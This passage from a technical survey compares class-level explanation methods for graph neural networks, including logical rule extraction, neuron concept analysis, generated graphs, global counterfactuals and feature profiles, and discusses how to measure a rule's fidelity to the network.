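PAGE, the clustering method by Shin and colleagues, doesn't use local explanations, so errors in them can't affect its result. It takes real training graphs from the centre of each cluster and searches for sets of nodes, one from each graph, with matching vectors. However, the network may not use the pattern that these graphs share.

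Luo and colleagues argue that PGExplainer has a global view of the network because it uses the same parameters to explain every graph. Sharing parameters makes scores more comparable between graphs (premise 2), but the output is still one set of edge scores per graph, and someone has to work out what the sets have in common. PGExplainer's reported gains in AUC also concern individual explanations, so they don't show whether a class-level statement is correct.

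### Concepts and logical rules

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2022), in *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*, take the step that PGExplainer leaves out. Their method, GLGExplainer, turns local explanations into a logical formula:

1. PGExplainer scores the edges of every graph. After a cut-off removes the low-scoring edges, each connected piece that remains counts as one local explanation.
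2. A small GNN converts each piece into a vector.
3. The method learns a few reference vectors and assigns each piece to the nearest one. The pieces assigned to the same vector form a concept, such as "house".
4. For each graph, it records which concepts are present.
5. A small neural network learns to reproduce the original GNN's predictions from this record, in a form that can be written as a formula with "and", "or" and "not".

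They tested it on three datasets. BAMultiShapes has 1,000 random graphs with houses, grids and wheels attached, and a graph belongs to class 1 if it contains exactly two of the three shapes. In the hospital dataset, each graph shows the face-to-face contacts around one person, and the GNN classifies that person as a doctor or a nurse.

| Test results | Agreement with the GNN's predictions | Agreement with the true labels | Purity of the concepts |
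|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.81 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Hospital contacts | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The most convincing result is that GLGExplainer's formula reproduced one of the GNN's mistakes. Graphs with all three shapes belong to class 0, but the GNN misclassified every one of them in the training set. The formula also put them in class 1, so it described the network rather than the labels.

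The result for Mutagenicity is weaker. The formula is roughly "mutagenic if there is a nitro group", which matches what chemists know. But Azzolin and colleagues chose the first step's cut-off to best match the annotated groups, so the annotations helped the method find them. The rule also fails to account for almost one in five predictions.

Grouping pieces into concepts addresses matching (premise 3), and "or" lets the formula keep subgroups separate (premise 6). The formula has to separate the classes, so a pattern equally common in both is of little use by itself, which helps with premise 5. Faithfulness (premise 1) must still be assumed, since the formula can't include a pattern that PGExplainer has dropped. Azzolin and colleagues suggest that poor agreement between the formula and the GNN could be a warning about the local explanations. Good agreement is less informative, because unfaithful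 explanations can also differ systematically between classes.

*GraphTrail* (Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues, 2024) likewise expresses a GNN's predictions as a Boolean formula over concepts. It uses symbolic regression, which searches through possible expressions for one that fits the data. Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LogicXGNN*, criticise rule-based methods for measuring agreement in a space of concepts that people can't interpret, instead of on the subgraphs that users see. They also reproduced GraphTrail and found that its rules depend on random elements of the procedure. Several formulas can fit the same predictions, so the description from one run may not be the only one possible.

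### Concepts in the network's own units

Other methods search the hidden vectors for concepts. GCExplainer (2021) groups nodes with similar vectors by k-means clustering and treats each cluster as a concept. In *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis* (2023), Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues instead study one neuron (one position in the node vectors) at a time and search for a description of the nodes on which it is active.

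The search starts from simple properties, such as "is nitrogen" or "is next to an oxygen", and joins them with "and", "or" and "not". At each step, it keeps only the most promising combinations. If $C$ is the set of nodes that fit a description, $T$ the set on which the neuron's activation exceeds a threshold, and $a_i$ the activation on node $i$, the score for one graph is

$$\text{score} = \frac{|C\cap T|}{|C\cup T|}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i\in C\cap T} a_i}{\sum_i a_i}$$

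Suppose a neuron is active on the three atoms of a nitro group and one neighbouring carbon, and 80% of its activation is on the nitro group. The description "belongs to a nitro group" then scores $3/4 \times 0.8 = 0.6$ on that graph. A description's final score is its average over graphs. To explain a class, the method lists the neurons that raise the class's score, with the best descriptions of each.

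In a three-layer GIN trained on MUTAG, one neuron matched the nitro group with a score of 0.93. The other neurons shown in the explanation of "mutagenic" scored only about 0.5, as the most important neurons generally did, so their descriptions leave out much of what they respond to. Neurons for carbon rings typically contributed more to the prediction than those for nitro groups. This makes sense if the dataset was the smaller version of MUTAG, as its seven atom types suggest, because every molecule in that version is a nitro compound.

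At least three neurons responded to nitro groups, so switching off one of them may have little effect even if the network needs the information. Equally accurate networks can also differ in how well this method explains them. Xuanyuan and colleagues found that networks trained for 100 and 400 epochs had the same test accuracy on MUTAG, but the neurons of the network trained for longer were harder to describe.

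Reading concepts from neurons does not require faithful, comparable attributions (premises 1 and 2), and verbal descriptions solve the matching problem (premise 3). However, the method needs a suitable list of basic properties. If a neuron responds to electric charge but the list contains only elements and neighbours, the search returns the closest available substitute.

A rule can be an exact account of a computation if the network has a suitable form. Ragno, in *On Logic-Based Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, gives the example of a layer that computes

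$$y = \sigma(5x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3 - 2.5)$$

from inputs that are 0 or 1. The answer is "yes" when the weighted sum exceeds 2.5, which happens if $x_1$ is present or if $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both present. The rule "$x_1$, or $x_2$ and $x_3$" is therefore exact for every possible input. An ordinary GNN doesn't consist of such layers, so Ragno's post-hoc version trains one to approximate the GNN, and the rule is exact only for the approximation.

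### Generated graphs

A method can also generate a new graph that the network assigns to the class with high probability. XGNN (2020) builds the graph one edge at a time, using reinforcement learning with the GNN's output as feedback. It needs hand-written rules for each kind of data, for example to keep molecules chemically possible. GNNInterpreter (2022) instead learns a probability distribution over graphs. It searches for graphs that have a high class probability and whose embeddings are similar to the average embedding of real graphs.

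A generated graph can meet both of these goals without being meaningful. Yue and colleagues show two generated graphs for the class "non-mutagenic", one with nearly every pair of nodes connected and the other close to a single long chain. Both had a class probability of almost 100% and a similarity above 0.9, but neither is useful for understanding real molecules. The network never trained on such graphs, so its confidence in them is a poor guide to how it classifies ordinary ones.

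GIN-Graph, the method that Yue and colleagues propose, adds a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell generated graphs from real ones. The generator minimises

$$L_G + \lambda\, L_c\big(\Phi(\hat g),\, c\big)$$

where $\hat g$ is the generated graph. $L_G$ is low when the discriminator mistakes the graph for a real one, $L_c$ is low when the GNN assigns it to class $c$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. To rate the results, they combine the similarity $s$, the class probability $p$ and a term $d$ for realistic density:

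$$v = \sqrt[3]{s\,p\,d}, \qquad d = e^{-(x-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Here $x$ is the number of edges per node, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its mean and standard deviation among real graphs of the class. For non-mutagenic molecules, these are 1.12 and 0.044. A chain of ten atoms has 0.9 edges per node, five standard deviations below the mean, so it scores about 0.015 even with $p = 1$ and $s = 0.9$. A nitro group by itself has 0.67 edges per node and would score even lower. The score therefore favours graphs that resemble whole molecules over the small patterns that might explain a prediction.

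| Average score of the 100 best graphs | GIN-Graph | GNNInterpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Mutagenic molecules | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Graphs with a house | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| Graphs shaped like a wheel | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Graphs without cycles | about 0 | about 0 |

GIN-Graph has an advantage in this comparison because its discriminator pushes it toward realistic graphs, which also score higher. Yue and colleagues tried 1,000 settings for GNNInterpreter but couldn't reproduce all of its published results. For the molecules, neither method produced graphs that showed both nitro and amino groups as signs of mutagenicity.

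In another experiment, the class of each graph depended on a small motif. The GNN was at least 99% accurate on intact graphs and at most 0.2% accurate after Yue and colleagues removed the motifs, so its accuracy depended on them. But the vectors of the motifs alone were far from those of real graphs, and Yue and colleagues infer that the motifs are not the graphs with the highest class probability. The graph that maximises a class score can therefore differ from the pattern the GNN uses to classify real graphs.

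Generating graphs avoids the premises about attributions and pooling, but adds the premise that the network treats generated graphs as it treats real ones. The problem of subgroups (premise 6) also remains, because a single best graph can't represent "a nitro group or an amino group". Sometimes the search fails. Azzolin and colleagues couldn't get XGNN to produce a graph with a probability of even 0.5 for class 0 of BAMultiShapes. When Xuanyuan and colleagues used XGNN on a dataset of film collaborations, it never got beyond a single node for the class "action".

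### Global counterfactuals

A global counterfactual method looks for a few graphs with the opposite prediction that are close to as many graphs of the class as possible. If $\mathcal G_c$ contains the graphs that the network assigns to class $c$, the coverage of a set $\mathcal C$ of counterfactual graphs is

$$\text{coverage}(\mathcal C) = \frac{\big|\{G\in\mathcal G_c : \min_{C\in\mathcal C} d(G,C)\le\theta\}\big|}{|\mathcal G_c|}$$

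where $d$ measures how many edits separate two graphs and $\theta$ is the largest number allowed. Suppose a network labels 100 molecules mutagenic. Counterfactual X is within three edits of 60 of them and Y is within three edits of 50, with 30 molecules in both groups. Together they cover 80%. A third candidate, Z, may reach 55 molecules, but if 50 of these are already close to X, then X and Z cover only 65%. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* mentions a post-hoc method that uses random walks for this kind of reasoning.

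Global counterfactuals don't depend on attributions, since running the network on a counterfactual graph is enough to confirm its prediction. They also allow for subgroups, because different molecules can be close to different counterfactuals. But knowing that a molecule is three edits from a counterfactual doesn't show which edits matter. The prediction might flip as soon as the molecule loses its nitro group, with the other two edits only making it look more like the counterfactual. Counterfactuals can also be as unrealistic as other generated graphs, unless the method restricts them to real ones.

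### Feature profiles that still average over examples

All the methods so far describe structure. Sahoo and Mishra (2026), in *GRAFT*, describe classes by node features, such as the words in a document. Their method selects ten nodes from each class, starting with the one closest to the class average and then repeatedly adding the node farthest from those already chosen. It applies Integrated Gradients to each node and averages the absolute scores:

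$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{e} |\mathrm{IG}_e|$$

The highest-ranked features form the class profile, which a language model can turn into a sentence. To test the method, Sahoo and Mishra added a feature to 95% of the nodes in one class and 5% of the other nodes, then retrained the GNN. The feature ranked among the top three for that class in all 11 combinations of dataset and architecture, and first in nine of them.

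This shows that GRAFT can detect an obvious shortcut, but not that the detection depends on the network. Sahoo and Mishra acknowledge that counting the most frequent features of the class would also have found the shortcut. A harder test would add a feature that is common in the class but that the network does not use, and check that GRAFT leaves it out of the profile.

The planted feature also appeared in the profiles of other classes, sometimes all of them. Sahoo and Mishra attribute this to the network relying on the feature more widely. Taking absolute values may also contribute, because a feature that counts strongly against a class then gets the same score as one that counts equally strongly for it. Absolute values also remove the completeness property of Integrated Gradients. Contributions of +3 and −2 add up to the true change in the output, which is 1, but their absolute values add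 up to 5.

GRAFT's scores share a unit (premise 2), and matching features is simple because each word is the same feature in every document (premise 3). The choice of examples remains a serious weakness (premise 4). When Sahoo and Mishra picked the ten nodes at random and used a simpler gradient method, the top 20 features of two selections had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.19 on the citation network Cora and 0.12 on another, CiteSeer, or about six and four shared features out of 20.

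GRAFT's own selection always gives the same profile for a given network only because it always picks the same nodes. It also favours unusual nodes by design and gives each of them the same weight as a typical one. When Sahoo and Mishra retrained the networks, the average similarity between profiles ranged from 0.13 to 0.46 across the 13 datasets.

Some of the highest similarity values are misleading, because profiles can be stable without containing enough information to classify anything. On Squirrel, a five-class dataset, the profiles for GIN had a similarity of 1.00. But with only the top 20 features, the network's accuracy was exactly 0.20 in every run, which is what guessing a single class would achieve.

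### How well a rule reproduces the predictions

For a class-level rule $r$, the natural measure of fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the network $\Phi$ on graphs that played no part in finding the rule:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbb{1}\big[r(G_i)=\Phi(G_i)\big]$$

Testing a rule on unseen graphs matters because a long enough rule could just list the training graphs. The result also needs a baseline. If the network labels 90 of 100 molecules harmless, the rule "always harmless" agrees with it 90% of the time. Calculating agreement separately for each predicted class and then averaging reduces this to 50%.

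An explanation's agreement with the true labels is a different measure from its agreement with the network. *Logical Distillation of Graph Neural Networks* (Pluska, Welke and colleagues, 2024) converts GNNs into decision trees built from logical statements. When a logical statement of the right kind determines the labels, the trees are more accurate than the GNNs they came from. A tree that corrects the network's mistakes must disagree with it on those graphs, so it may describe the data better than it describes the network.

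Even perfect agreement doesn't show that a rule matches the network's computation. In Ragno's example, suppose $x_2$ and $x_3$ never occur together without $x_1$ in the dataset. The shorter rule "$x_1$" then reproduces every prediction, although the layer would also output "yes" for $x_2$ and $x_3$ together without $x_1$.

In a more realistic case, BA-2Motifs, the rule "contains a house" reproduces every prediction of any perfect classifier. One such classifier, GESN, apparently relied on the average number of neighbours instead. Adding one edge to the random part of a graph with a cycle raises its average to that of a graph with a house. If GESN does use the average, its prediction should then switch to "house", while the rule still gives "cycle". Testing on unaltered graphs would not reveal this difference, however many were used.

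A better evaluation therefore includes altered graphs. The evaluation in the paper on class-level self-explainability masks the subgraphs or prototypes that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the predictions change. By this test, ProtGNN and PGIB, two earlier self-explaining networks with class prototypes, failed to give faithful class-level explanations. Masking has the usual problems of deleting parts of a graph, but it can reveal when a rule only correlates with the predictions.

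The final explanation is also worth checking because, as *LogicXGNN* warns, a rule can have the correct fidelity value and still be trivial or chemically meaningless. Suppose a concept is labelled "nitro group", but its cluster also contains other small pieces with an oxygen atom. A formula that uses the cluster may agree with the network 95% of the time, while the rule a chemist reads, "contains a nitro group", agrees much less often. Geng and colleagues therefore propose data-grounded fidelity, which evaluates explanations in their final form as graphs.

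### When the reasons within a class differ

Class-level explanations work best when a few patterns account for most predictions. Suppose a network labels 1,000 molecules mutagenic, 700 because of a nitro group, 250 because of an amino group and 50 because of 50 different rare structures. The rule "nitro or amino group" covers 95% of them, but only a local explanation could help a chemist who has to decide about one of the other 50. Adding a clause for each rare structure would make the rule little more than a list of local explanations.

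Local methods are still useful when the class-level rule is complete. In BAMultiShapes, a graph can belong to class 1 because it contains a house and a grid, a house and a wheel, or a grid and a wheel. The rule lists all three pairs, and a good local explanation shows which pair a given graph contains. Rules work better when a class depends on something being absent, because they can include "not".

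Class-level and local explanations can be combined by using a class-level rule to find the graphs that need individual attention. GLGExplainer's rules gave a different class from the GNN for about 19% of the Mutagenicity test molecules. The class-level explanation is known to fail on these molecules, so local explanations, checked by deleting the parts they highlight, would add the most there.
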